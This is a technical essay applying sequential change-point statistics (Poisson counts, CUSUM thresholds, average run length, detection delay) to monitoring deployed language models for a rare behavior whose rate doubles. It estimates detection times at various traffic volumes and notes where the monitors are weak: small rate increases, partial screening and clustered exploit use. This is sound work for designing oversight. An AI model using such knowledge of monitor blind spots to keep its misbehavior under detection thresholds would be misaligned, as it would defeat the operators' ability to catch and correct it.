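# Sequential Change-Point Detection for Rare Events in AI Behavior Monitoring

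## Rare events, change points and false alarms

Sequential change-point detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detecting changes in a process while data are still arriving. It began in factories, where the control charts Walter Shewhart described in 1931 and the cumulative-sum rule E. S. Page published in 1954 helped inspectors stop faulty production lines without often halting sound ones. Engineers and epidemiologists later applied the same methods to power networks, seismic sensors and disease outbreaks. Every application involves a trade-off between detecting real changes early and avoiding false alarms.

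Operators of large language models face this trade-off at very low event rates. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so a behavior can be missing from every test and still appear in daily use. They sample each test query many times, estimate how likely it is to produce the behavior, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast misuse risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are useful before a release, but they are too imprecise to show a doubling in the rate, so an operator who wants to detect one has to monitor the deployed stream.

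In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a discussion paper dated June 2026, the statistician Yao Xie makes a general case for monitoring systems after release. Xie argues that acceptable behavior at release may not last because prompts shift, developers update models, retrieved documents change, and hostile users try new approaches. Xie proposes reducing each interaction to a score and raising an alarm the first time a statistic built from the scores passes a threshold. The alarm might lead to an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature. The paper is a position statement and contains no experiment, but its scheme applies directly to rare misbehavior if each output scores 1 when it shows the behavior and 0 otherwise.

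Suppose a behavior appears once in a million outputs, and at some unknown moment its rate doubles to two in a million. Each day a grader (a classifier, an AI judge or a person) checks some number of outputs, called the screened volume, which may be far below total traffic. For now, we assume the grader makes no mistakes. How soon can the operator detect the increase?

### Counting rare events

Suppose the grader checks a million outputs a day, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of showing the behavior. With so many trials and so small a chance, the day's count N follows, to a very close approximation, the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected count μ:

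P(N = k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

Here μ is 1 before the change and 2 after it.

| Events in a day | Chance before the change | Chance after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 27.1% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 18.0% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 14.3% |

The two columns overlap heavily, so a single day's data provides little evidence for one over the other. Some prompts are much more likely than others to elicit the behavior, but the Poisson formula still holds if each output has only a small chance of showing it and the outputs are independent. The baseline rate of one in a million is then an average over the traffic.

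A Poisson process extends this to continuous time. Counts in separate stretches of time are independent, and each has a Poisson distribution whose mean is the number of events expected in that stretch. Setting k = 0 in the formula gives a probability of e^(−μ) of seeing no events when μ are expected, so the gaps between events have an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, which means that a long quiet spell does not make the next event any more likely to come soon. Nearly one gap in ten is shorter than a tenth of the average, so events bunch together by chance.

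These formulas depend on the expected number of baseline events, which is the number of outputs screened per day times the baseline rate times the number of days. At a baseline rate of one per million, ten million screened outputs carry ten expected baseline events whether the grader takes one day or ten to screen them. A company that serves a billion outputs a day but screens only 100,000 of them expects 0.1 baseline events a day, the same as a small service that screens all 100,000 of its daily outputs.

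Statisticians have used such clocks elsewhere. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (Laub, El Karoui and colleagues, 2020) studied calls to a French insurer, where whether a day was a weekday or a Saturday explained nearly 97% of the variation in daily calls. It measured both detection delay and the wait for a false alarm in calls instead of hours. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) describes an "exposure clock" that advances only when someone collects a sample.

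The weak point of a Poisson model is its assumption that events are independent. A user who finds a prompt that works may send it forty times, producing forty events from one discovery. An operator who assumes a Poisson process may mistake this burst for a higher rate. Xie warns that interactions with a deployed model form a dependent, adaptive process, because earlier answers, tool results and user feedback shape later prompts. Xie prefers to look for a change in the distribution of the next score given everything that came before, which is harder to specify than a single rate. Hospital surveillance has long dealt with clustered events of this kind, but the calculations below assume independence.

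### Why a daily significance test fails

The change point is the unknown moment at which the rate shifts. Detection delay is the time from the change point to the alarm, and an alarm before the change point is a false alarm. The average run length (ARL) is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between delay and ARL with a simulated stream whose mean rises slightly at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

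A simpler method, running an ordinary significance test on fresh data every morning, will eventually raise a false alarm if the daily chance of one is fixed above zero. At the 5% level, the alarm threshold in the table is four events a day, because three or more occur by chance on 8% of days and four or more on only 1.9%. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.981^30, or about 44%, over 30 days, 85% over 100 days, and 99.9% over a year. The average wait for a false alarm is 53 days, and a stricter level would only lengthen it.

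Pooling all the data collected so far, instead of testing each day alone, slows the buildup of false positives but doesn't stop it. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the chance of at least one false positive when investigators repeatedly test accumulating trial data at the 5% level. It is 14% after five tests, 19% after ten, 37% after a hundred and 53% after a thousand, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. Web companies had the same problem when customers began watching live dashboards of their experiments. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, report that by 10,000 observations, a common size for such experiments, continuous checking can more than double the false-positive rate.

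Pocock's remedy was to fix the number of looks in advance and make each test stricter, with a level of about 1% per test for ten looks. Monitoring of a deployed model has no planned end, so the number of looks can't be fixed in advance. One alternative is to cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm by using an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone checks it. Most change-detection methods instead allow for an eventual false alarm and control the average run length (ARL), the expected time until one occurs.

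For standard detectors, the average run length (ARL) to a false alarm is nearly enough to describe the risk of false alarms over time. Pollak and Tartakovsky showed in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* that the time to a false alarm becomes approximately exponential when the threshold is high, and an exponential distribution has only one parameter. With an ARL of ten years, the chance of a false alarm is then about 10% in the first year and 63% within ten. The ARL alone does not guarantee this pattern. A rule with a 50% chance of sounding an alarm on the first morning, and that otherwise waited twenty years, would also have an ARL of about ten years. Ramdas shows that a class of detectors called e-detectors rules out such a high early risk, because if the design guarantees an ARL of b days, the chance of a false alarm by day t is at most t/b.

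### Measuring the evidence for a doubled rate

A better detector carries evidence over from one day to the next. The natural measure is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much better the data fit the changed rate than the baseline rate. Let λ be the number of baseline events expected per day, and suppose that N events occur in t days. Leaving out factors that cancel, the likelihood of the data is λ^N e^(−λt) at the baseline rate and (rλ)^N e^(−rλt) if the rate has risen r-fold. Dividing the second expression by the first and taking logarithms gives

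log-likelihood ratio = N ln r − (r − 1)λt

For a doubling of the event rate, the log-likelihood ratio is 0.693N − λt. Each observed event adds 0.693, and each event expected at the baseline rate subtracts 1, so the total rises when events arrive at more than 1.44 times the baseline rate. Lindon and Kallus (2024) note in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* that, for a proportional change, the ratio depends only on the observed count and the expected baseline count, not on when events occur within the period, even if traffic varies from hour to hour.

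After the change, events arrive at rλ a day, so the log-likelihood ratio grows on average by rλ ln r − (r − 1)λ a day. This is the information rate:

information rate = λ(r ln r − r + 1)

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence per unit of time between the changed and unchanged processes. If the event rate doubles, the bracket is 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386, so an operator gains 0.386 units of evidence per expected baseline event. A tenfold rise yields 14.0 units and a 10% rise only 0.005. The 10% figure is so small because the bracket is close to (r − 1)²/2 for small increases.

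Before the change, the same total drifts downward by 0.307 per expected baseline event. If an operator kept adding from launch, the total would be near −307 after a thousand expected baseline events. If the rate then doubled, it would take almost 800 more expected baseline events to bring the total back to zero. The detector therefore has to allow for a change that began recently. The CUSUM rule does this by never letting the total fall below zero.

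The link between delay and ARL comes from asking how often chance alone could carry the total to a high threshold. While the rate is still at baseline, the likelihood ratio counted from any one starting moment has at most a 1/A chance of ever reaching A, a bound that Lindon and Kallus derive for Poisson processes. A detector with no knowledge of the change point has to consider many starting moments. The useful ones coincide with events, since the total only falls in between, and events arrive about once per expected baseline event. If each start has a chance of roughly 1/A of leading to a false alarm, about A expected baseline events will pass before one does. The ARL is therefore A, up to a constant factor, and the threshold on the logarithmic scale is ln A. After the change, the total climbs to that threshold at the information rate:

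detection delay ≈ ln(ARL) / information rate

When the ARL and the detection delay are both measured in expected baseline events, the divisor for a doubling of the rate is 0.386. An ARL of 1,000 then gives a delay of ln(1,000)/0.386, or about 18. At a million screened outputs a day, with one baseline event expected per day, false alarms occur once every 1,000 days on average and detection takes roughly 18 days. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about six days. A daily test that alarms on six or more events has an ARL of 1,683 days and takes 60 days on average to detect a doubling, whereas the formula gives 19 days for a detector that accumulates evidence at the same ARL.

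These figures are rough. Xie and colleagues give the ratio as a limit for very large ARLs, and at practical ARLs the constants it omits can change the answer by several expected baseline events. Individual cases vary further by chance, since after 18 expected baseline events at the doubled rate, the log-likelihood ratio averages 6.9 with a standard deviation of about 4. The theory is also less certain for streams in which one event makes others more likely. For these, *Sequential change-point detection for mutually exciting point processes over networks* (2021) offers a similar ratio as a conjecture and leaves the full proof to later work.

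Delay also depends on when the change comes and on what happened just before it. Statisticians handle this in two ways. The first is to judge a detector by its worst case. Gary Lorden's measure takes the least favorable change point and the least favorable history before it, such as a quiet spell that has left the detection statistic at its lowest. Moshe Pollak's milder measure also takes the least favorable change point but averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet sounded. The second approach, due to Albert Shiryaev, treats the change point as random, with a prior distribution that usually gives the change the same probability of arriving each day if it has not arrived already. Detectors are then judged by their average delay, subject to a limit on the probability of an alarm before the change. An operator with a record of past shifts can estimate the daily probability, but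 an operator without one has to guess. The worst-case measures don't require this probability, but they assume less favorable conditions than those in which most changes occur.

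## CUSUM on a one-in-a-million behavior that doubles

In the cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule, which Page introduced in 1954, an inspector gives each sampled item a score that tends to be negative while quality is good and positive after it declines. The inspector adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and acts when the total reaches a threshold h. Page judged such rules by their average run length (ARL), the average number of items sampled before the inspector acts.

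If the scores are log-likelihood ratios, the rule is equivalent to repeating a kind of test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald's test adds up log-likelihood ratios until the total reaches an upper limit, which favors the changed rate, or a lower limit, which favors the baseline. Polunchenko (2016) recounts in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* that Page noticed CUSUM repeats this test with its lower limit at zero. Each time a test ends in favor of the baseline, a new one begins.

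### The rule for a doubled rate

J. M. Lucas adapted CUSUM to counts in 1985. Ward, Dilillo and colleagues (2022), in *Poisson-FOCuS*, a paper on detecting gamma-ray bursts, give the update as

new total = max(0, old total + N ln r − (r − 1)λ)

The last two terms are the log-likelihood ratio for the latest period, in which N events occurred and λ were expected at baseline. For example, if the test is for a doubling, the baseline is one expected event per day and the total starts at zero, then daily counts of 0, 3 and 2 give totals of 0, 1.08 and 1.47.

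Daily totals discard the times of the events. Laub and colleagues point out that aggregated counts don't show how long the statistic stayed at zero during a period, or whether it crossed the threshold partway through. An operator who logs the time of every flagged output can avoid this loss by updating the statistic continuously. It then jumps by ln 2, or 0.693, at each event. Between events it falls at a steady rate, losing 1 in the time it takes for one event to be expected at the baseline rate. If it reaches zero, it stays there until the next event.

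The table shows the statistic over seven events, starting from zero. Each gap is the number of events expected in that interval at the baseline rate, so the average gap is 1 at baseline and 0.5 after the rate doubles.

| Event | Gap before it | Statistic just before | Statistic just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
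| 5 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.77 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 1.57 | 2.27 |

The first two events bring the statistic to 1.09. A long gap follows, in which the baseline rate would produce 1.9 events on average. The statistic falls to zero once 1.09 events would have been expected and stays there for the rest of the gap. Five events in quick succession then raise it to 2.27.

Without resets, the total after the seventh event would be only 0.65, because the seven jumps add 4.85 and the 4.2 baseline events expected by then are subtracted. The resets cancel the 0.8 that the total would have lost before event 1 and the 0.81 it would have lost before event 3. The CUSUM statistic is therefore the log-likelihood ratio counted from event 3 onward, which is five jumps of 0.693 minus the 1.2 baseline events expected since then.

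The resets let CUSUM detect a change without knowing when it began. The log-likelihood ratio counted from any past moment equals the current value of the unreset total minus its value at that moment, so it is largest when counted from the moment the unreset total was lowest. The resets subtract this lowest value. The CUSUM statistic therefore always equals the largest log-likelihood ratio in favor of a doubled rate over all possible starting moments, and the operator only has to store one number. The resets also keep a long period at the baseline rate from building up a negative total that later evidence would have to offset.

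When CUSUM raises an alarm, it also estimates when the rate changed. The most likely change point is the last time the statistic was at zero, as Figueroa-López and Ólafsson (2016) note in *Change-Point Detection for Lévy Processes*. If the statistic in the table later reached the threshold without returning to zero, the estimate would be the time of event 3. The operator could then compare that time with the dates of model updates and other releases.

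### Average run length and detection delay

The statistic follows the same path as the backlog of work in a single-server queue. Jobs arrive at random, each requires 0.693 units of work, and the server completes one unit of work per unit of time until nothing is left. At the baseline rate, 0.693 units of work arrive per unit of time, so the server keeps up and is idle 31% of the time. After a doubling, 1.386 units arrive per unit of time and the backlog grows without limit. The ARL is the average time until the backlog first reaches h by chance at the baseline rate.

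Mathematicians have developed several ways to calculate such times. Ivanovs and Yamazaki (2021), for instance, derived exact expressions for the ARL and delay of CUSUM for a broad family of distributions in *A series expansion formula of the scale matrix*. For a doubling of a Poisson rate, two short approximations are enough. They are our own calculation, and both are in expected baseline events:

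ARL ≈ 4.10e^h − 3.26h − 3.97

detection delay from a zero start ≈ h/0.386 − 1.96

To derive the ARL, treat each departure from zero as an attempt that ends either back at zero or at the threshold. The first event of an attempt raises the likelihood ratio from 1 to 2. While the rate is at baseline, the likelihood ratio behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, so its average at the end of an attempt is still 2. It is 1 if the statistic has returned to zero. If the statistic has reached the threshold, the likelihood ratio averages 1.259e^h, which is more than e^h because the last event usually carries the statistic somewhat past h. Writing p for the chance that an attempt ends in a false alarm,

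2 = (1 − p) + 1.259e^h p

and therefore p = 1/(1.259e^h − 1). On average, it takes 1/p attempts to produce a false alarm.

If every attempt ran until the statistic returned to zero, it would take an average of 1 for the first event to arrive and another 2.26 for the statistic to fall back to zero, or 3.26 in total. Multiplying 3.26 by the expected number of attempts, 1.259e^h − 1, gives 4.10e^h − 3.26. But the last attempt stops at the alarm, when the statistic is on average 0.22 above h. The statistic drifts down by 0.307 per expected baseline event, so its descent to zero would have taken 3.26 × (h + 0.22). Subtracting this gives the formula above. Polunchenko gives the general form, in which the ARL is the average length of an attempt divided by the chance that it ends at the threshold.

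The delay formula is simpler to derive. After the change, the log-likelihood ratio grows at the information rate, 0.386 per expected baseline event. It has to rise by h plus an average overshoot of 0.24 at the doubled rate. The resets reduce the required rise by cancelling some of the falls between events. If the statistic starts at zero, it stays there until the first event, which takes 0.5 on average. Each time it leaves zero, it has an even chance of falling back and waiting there for another 0.5 on average. The expected waits at zero add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 and so on, or 1 in total, which cancels a fall of 1. The delay is then (h + 0.24 − 1)/0.386, which is h/0.386 − 1.96.

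With h = 4.54, e^h is 93.7 and the ARL is 384 − 14.8 − 4.0, or about 365. The delay is 11.8 − 1.96, or about 9.8. At a million screened outputs a day, that means one false alarm a year on average and a delay of about ten days. Nearly 20 events occur in that time, about twice as many as the baseline rate would produce. An alarm requires at least seven events, since six jumps add up to only 4.16.

The method above can be checked against run lengths that Bourke (2021) computed numerically and confirmed by simulation in *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process*. Bourke reads the statistic just before each jump instead of just after, so his threshold of 2.77 corresponds to 3.46 here. He also starts the statistic halfway to the threshold. He reports an average of 100 events until a false alarm at baseline and 7.9 until detection of a doubling. The method above gives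 99.8 and 7.8 from the same starting point.

The next table compares the delay formula with the simpler ratio from the previous section, ln(ARL) divided by the information rate.

| ARL | Threshold h | Delay from a zero start | ln(ARL)/0.386 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.33 | 6.7 | 11.9 |
| 365 | 4.54 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.52 | 12.3 | 17.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.80 | 18.2 | 23.8 |

The simpler ratio overstates the delay by five or six expected baseline events throughout. Most of the gap comes from the factor of 4.10 in the ARL formula, which puts the threshold about 1.4 below ln(ARL). The rest comes from the 1.96 in the delay formula. At an ARL of 365, the ratio overstates the delay by more than half.

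Bourke's halfway start comes from a 1982 proposal by Lucas and R. B. Crosier for processes that may already be faulty when monitoring begins. This applies to a newly released model, whose rate may be above the old baseline from the first day. If the rate has already doubled and h is 4.54, starting the statistic at half of h, 2.27, cuts the delay from 9.8 to 6.2. The average time to the first false alarm falls only from 365 to about 345.

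### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, introduced the worst-case measure of delay from the previous section and used it to compare rules. If ν is the change point and T is the time of the alarm, the measure is

worst-case delay = the largest average of (T − ν)⁺, over every ν and every history before ν

The small plus sign means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. Lorden's problem is to minimize this quantity among all rules whose ARL is at least a chosen value γ. The rules can use past data in any way but can't use future data.

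Lorden proved that CUSUM solves the problem in the limit of very large γ. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that it does so exactly for every γ above 1, provided the observations are independent and come one at a time. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson outline the argument. Let S be the largest likelihood ratio over all possible starting moments. Moustakides showed that every rule's worst-case delay is at least a certain ratio. The numerator is the average sum of max(S, 1) over all observations before the alarm. The denominator is the average sum of 1 − S over those observations where S is below 1. Both averages assume that the rate never changes. Among rules with the same ARL, stopping as soon as S is high makes the numerator as small as possible, because large values of S do not accumulate, and makes the denominator as large as possible. CUSUM therefore has the smallest possible ratio, and its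 worst-case delay equals that ratio.

CUSUM's worst-case delay occurs when the change arrives while the statistic is at zero. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* (2014) explains why for a continuously varying signal, and the same reasoning holds for events. The statistic can't fall below zero, and its future depends on the past only through its current value. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) notes that Pollak's measure, which averages over histories, gives CUSUM the same value, because the statistic is also at zero when monitoring starts. For the doubling with h = 4.54, the delay is 9.8 on either measure. If the change comes after a long period at baseline, the statistic is usually somewhat above zero already, and we calculate an average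 delay of just under 9.

Moustakides's theorem applies directly to daily counts, as long as the rate changes between one day's count and the next. Optimality for a continuous record of events took much longer to prove. El Karoui, Loisel and Salhi (2017), in *Minimax Optimality in Robust Detection of a Disorder Time in Doubly-Stochastic Poisson Processes*, report that researchers had considered the Poisson case proven when no complete proof existed. The difficulty was with rate increases. When the rate falls, the statistic drifts smoothly up to the threshold, but when it rises, the statistic crosses by a jump, and the functions that describe its performance become discontinuous. El Karoui and colleagues proved that CUSUM is optimal for a proportional change in a Poisson rate, even when the baseline varies over time. They measure both the delay and the run length in events instead of hours,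 which suits an operator whose traffic rises and falls.

Figueroa-López and Ólafsson proved the result for a constant baseline in a different way. They assumed that the change could come only at evenly spaced moments, adapted Moustakides's proof to that case, and then shrank the spacing toward zero. Their theorem measures delay in ordinary time and also covers processes in which jump sizes change.

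All these theorems assume that the operator knows both the baseline rate and the rate after the change, and that the change is abrupt and lasts until the alarm. *Detecting Abrupt changes in Point Processes* (2025) treats the need to know both rates as the main limitation of the traditional approach. A laboratory can estimate a baseline from past data, but it rarely knows in advance how large an increase will be. A detector designed for a doubling will still respond to a tripling, though later than one designed for a tripling. An increase of less than 44% is a more serious problem for the doubling detector, because its statistic still drifts downward and reaches the threshold only by chance.

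Lorden's criterion penalizes each additional day of delay equally, which is reasonable for a rate that doubles and stays there, since each day then brings the same number of extra events. If the harm from delay grows exponentially, as it might while a working exploit spreads among users, CUSUM can perform arbitrarily badly compared with the best rule, according to Figueroa-López and Ólafsson. They add that other researchers have found a simple modification of CUSUM that is optimal in this case.

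Bourke objects that quality control engineers often cite the theorem to call the log-likelihood version of CUSUM optimal, without adding that this refers to the worst case. He looked for designs that do better when the statistic starts halfway to the threshold. For a doubling with an ARL of 100 events, he found one that subtracts slightly less between events relative to the size of each jump. It needs 7.75 events on average to detect the change, compared with 7.93 for the standard design. He also found improvements when the process had run at baseline for a long time before the change, but they reached 10% only for small increases and very short ARLs. For the doubling, an operator loses little by using the standard design.

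### Comparison with fixed windows

Many monitoring systems count the events in a fixed-length window and raise an alarm if the count is too high. The window length is hard to choose because a short window holds too few events to reveal a moderate increase, while a long one mixes data from after the change with data from before it, when events were rarer.

The CUSUM statistic is the largest log-likelihood ratio over all windows that end at the present moment, so CUSUM is equivalent to checking windows of every length at once, with a different limit for each. At h = 4.54, it raises an alarm as soon as one of these windows contains 10 events where 2 were expected, 14 where 5 were expected, 21 where 10 were expected, or 36 where 20 were expected. Longer windows require a proportionally smaller excess.

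Ward and colleagues used this fact to show how to choose r in CUSUM, for any window length and significance threshold, so that every count that triggers the window test also triggers CUSUM. With h = 4.54 and r = 2, the matching window is long enough to expect 11.8 baseline events, and its test triggers at 24. If a window of that length contains 24 events, its log-likelihood ratio is above 4.54, and the CUSUM statistic is at least as large as that ratio. CUSUM also detects increases that are too brief or too gradual for this window test. Conversely, Ward and colleagues proved that whenever CUSUM raises an alarm, a window test of some length would have raised one at the same threshold, but an operator would have to know that length beforehand to benefit.

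They conclude that CUSUM is at least as powerful as a window test, but they compare the two at the same threshold, not the same ARL. CUSUM then triggers whenever the window test does and at other times too, so it also has more false alarms. The theorem for Poisson processes shows that, at equal ARL, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay among a class of rules that includes window tests.

The size of the advantage depends on the window. An operator could count events in consecutive windows of 10 expected baseline events and raise an alarm at 17 or more. The chance of a false alarm is then 2.7% per window, which gives an ARL of 370, almost the same as for CUSUM with h = 4.54. After a doubling, each full window has a 78% chance of reaching 17. The average delay is 12.8 if the rate doubles at the start of a window, and up to 17.6 if it doubles partway through a window with no events so far.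 The worst-case delay for CUSUM is 9.8.

CUSUM is faster here even though, in a stretch of data where the baseline rate predicts 10 events, it requires 21 to raise an alarm and the window test requires only 17. CUSUM needs the stricter limit because it checks at every moment and over stretches of every length, which creates many more opportunities for a false alarm. But the operator never has to wait for a window to end, and the stretch that triggers the alarm can begin wherever the increase did.

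Very short windows do much worse. The daily test from the previous section, with its limit of six events, takes 60 days on average to detect a doubling. With a threshold of 6.03, CUSUM has the same ARL and a worst-case delay of 13.7 days.

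## How long the doubling takes to flag at different traffic volumes

The CUSUM formulas give both ARL and delay in expected baseline events, so an operator needs only the screened volume to convert them into calendar time. We assume that the operator screens every output, the grader makes no mistakes, and the baseline rate is known to be one in a million.

Take a service that produces 10 million outputs a day. It expects 10 baseline events a day, so an ARL of one year is 3,650 expected baseline events. The threshold then has to satisfy

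4.10e^h − 3.26h − 3.97 = 3,650

The exponential term is by far the largest. Ignoring the other two terms gives h ≈ ln(3,650/4.10) = 6.79, and solving again with that value in the smaller terms gives 6.80. The delay is 6.80/0.386 − 1.96, or about 15.6 expected baseline events, which takes 1.6 days at 10 baseline events a day. For one false alarm in ten years, the ARL is 36,500, the threshold is 9.10, and the delay is 21.6 expected baseline events, or 2.2 days.

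| Outputs screened per day | Delay with one false alarm a year | Delay with one false alarm in ten years | Events before the alarm (one false alarm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 44 days | 98 days | 9 |
| 1 million | 9.8 days | 15.6 days | 20 |
| 10 million | 1.6 days | 2.2 days | 31 |
| 100 million | 5.2 hours | 6.6 hours | 43 |
| 1 billion | 40 minutes | 48 minutes | 55 |

These delays are averages for a change that arrives while the statistic is at zero, which is the worst case. Individual delays vary a lot. At a million outputs a day and one false alarm a year, we estimate a standard deviation of about six days around the average of 9.8 days. The formulas are least accurate at low thresholds. For the smallest service, they give 44 days, while an exact calculation gives 46.

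Making false alarms ten times rarer adds between five and six expected baseline events to the delay at every volume. For a service with a billion outputs a day, that is less than nine minutes. For one with 100,000, it is 54 days, which more than doubles the wait. The additional harm is nearly the same for both, because a doubled rate produces one extra event for each expected baseline event. An operator who moves from one false alarm a year to one in ten years can therefore expect five or six more of these extra events before each real doubling is flagged.

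### Traffic at real services

The best public count of chatbot messages comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on ChatGPT's consumer product. According to its opening lines, which National Review quotes, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. That is about 2.6 billion messages a day, or 3.7 per weekly user. If each message receives one answer, a behavior that occurs in one in a million answers appears about 2,600 times a day, or once every 33 seconds.

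We found no message count newer than the one for July 2025, which the trade outlet PYMNTS was still citing in mid-2026 in *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion. At 3.7 messages each per day, they would send roughly 4.4 billion a day. The true figure may be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people who keep using ChatGPT send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

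The same ratio gives a rough estimate of traffic at smaller services. PYMNTS cites a report that Anthropic's Claude had 56 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026. If they wrote as often as ChatGPT's weekly users, they would send about 200 million messages a day, though many monthly users are probably less active. A product with 27,000 weekly users would handle about 100,000 messages a day.

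| Service | Outputs per day | Delay with one false alarm a year | Delay with one false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with 27,000 weekly users | 100,000 | 44 days | 98 days |
| Claude, mid-2026 (rough estimate) | 200 million | 2.8 hours | 3.5 hours |
| ChatGPT, July 2025 | 2.6 billion | 17 minutes | 20 minutes |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 (rough estimate) | 4.4 billion | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |

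Developer traffic is harder to count in requests because companies report it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its programming interface in October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, or 4.6 billion requests if a typical request used 10,000 tokens. An operator who screened them all would detect a doubling in about 10 minutes. If a typical request used 100,000 tokens, as a long session with a coding agent easily can, there would be 460 million requests a day and the delay would be about 80 minutes. The baseline rate has to use the same unit as the traffic count, because one in a million requests and one in a million agent sessions are different rates if a session contains hundreds of requests.

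Google's traffic also shows why the detector should count expected events per output instead of per day. It was 7 billion tokens a minute a year earlier, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and Rijo reports growth of 40% in the latest three months. Suppose traffic at a service with a million outputs a day grew by 40% and the operator kept subtracting one expected event a day. Events would arrive 40% faster even though the rate per output had not changed. With h = 4.54, we calculate that the average time between false alarms would fall from 365 days to about 38. Subtracting one expected event for every million outputs screened avoids this.

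### Events before the alarm

Higher traffic shortens the wait for an alarm, but with one false alarm a year, the number of harmful events before the alarm rises from about 9 at 100,000 outputs a day to 55 at a billion. Half of these events would have happened even if the rate had not doubled.

The number rises because a larger service expects more baseline events in a year, so it needs a higher threshold to keep the same calendar ARL. If a service with a billion outputs a day used the threshold of 4.54 that suits one with a million, it would detect a doubling in 14 minutes, after about 20 events, but it would have a false alarm every nine hours.

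At the largest volumes, responding to the doubling will probably take longer than detecting it. After a doubling, a service with a billion outputs a day produces about 83 events an hour. If its engineers need a day to find the cause and reverse it, around 2,000 events will occur in that time, compared with 55 before the alarm. A faster detector could prevent at most a few dozen events. At a million outputs a day, detection takes ten days and a one-day response adds only two events, so the detector matters more at that volume.

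These figures apply only if the operator screens every output. If the operator screens a fraction, the delay is the one for the screened volume. Screening a tenth of the outputs lengthens the delay between 4.5-fold and 8-fold at the volumes in the first table. The increase is less than tenfold because the screened outputs contain fewer baseline events per year, which permits a lower threshold.

The harm grows faster than the wait, because events in unscreened outputs don't add to the statistic. If a service produces a billion outputs a day but screens a random million of them, it detects a doubling after 9.8 days. By then, screening has found about 20 events, but users have encountered about 20,000. Screening every output would have limited that total to 55. If screening is expensive, the operator can compare its cost with this reduction in events, which is far larger than any reduction from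 a better detection rule.

### Smaller and larger increases

The delay also depends strongly on the size of the increase. The information rate per expected baseline event is 0.019 for a 20% rise, 0.386 for a doubling (about 20 times as much evidence as a 20% rise), and 14.0 for a tenfold rise (36 times as much as a doubling).

We calculated the following delays for a million screened outputs a day. Each row uses a CUSUM designed for the increase in that row. Extra events are those above the number expected at the baseline rate.

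| Increase | Delay with one false alarm a year | Delay with one false alarm in ten years | Extra events before the alarm (one false alarm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73 days | 174 days | 15 |
| Doubling | 9.8 days | 15.6 days | 10 |
| Tenfold | 12 hours | 16 hours | 4 or 5 |

The longest delay is nearly 150 times the shortest, but the number of extra events before the alarm varies only about threefold. A small increase goes unnoticed for months, but it adds only one event every five days. A tenfold rise adds nine a day, and the alarm usually comes after about five events in all. If every event does the same harm, slow detection of a small increase allows less harm than the delay alone suggests. This does not hold if the increase is a sign of something worse, such as a fault that is still spreading.

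Dividing ln(ARL) by the information rate ranks the delays correctly but estimates their size poorly. For the 20% rise with one false alarm a year, it gives 314 days instead of 73. The statistic moves in such small steps that it takes a long time to reach any given height by chance, so an ARL of a year needs a threshold of only 2.21, compared with the ln(365) = 5.90 used in the ratio. The resets also cancel almost 1 unit of the statistic's falls on the way up, which is a large part of a 2.21-unit climb. For the tenfold rise, the ratio gives 10 hours, slightly less than the true delay.

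A longer ARL also delays detection much more when the increase is small. Lengthening the ARL tenfold adds to the delay by at most ln(10) divided by the information rate. That is 123 expected baseline events for a 20% rise, 6 for a doubling and 0.16 for a tenfold rise. In the table, moving to one false alarm in ten years adds 101 days for the 20% rise and four hours for the tenfold rise.

Small increases can be impractical to detect at low traffic. At 100,000 outputs a day, a CUSUM designed for a 20% rise and set to average one false alarm a year takes about six months to detect that rise. An alarm is then only weak evidence that the rate has risen, because the CUSUM would raise one after a year on average even if nothing had changed. At a billion outputs a day, the same increase takes about ten hours to detect.

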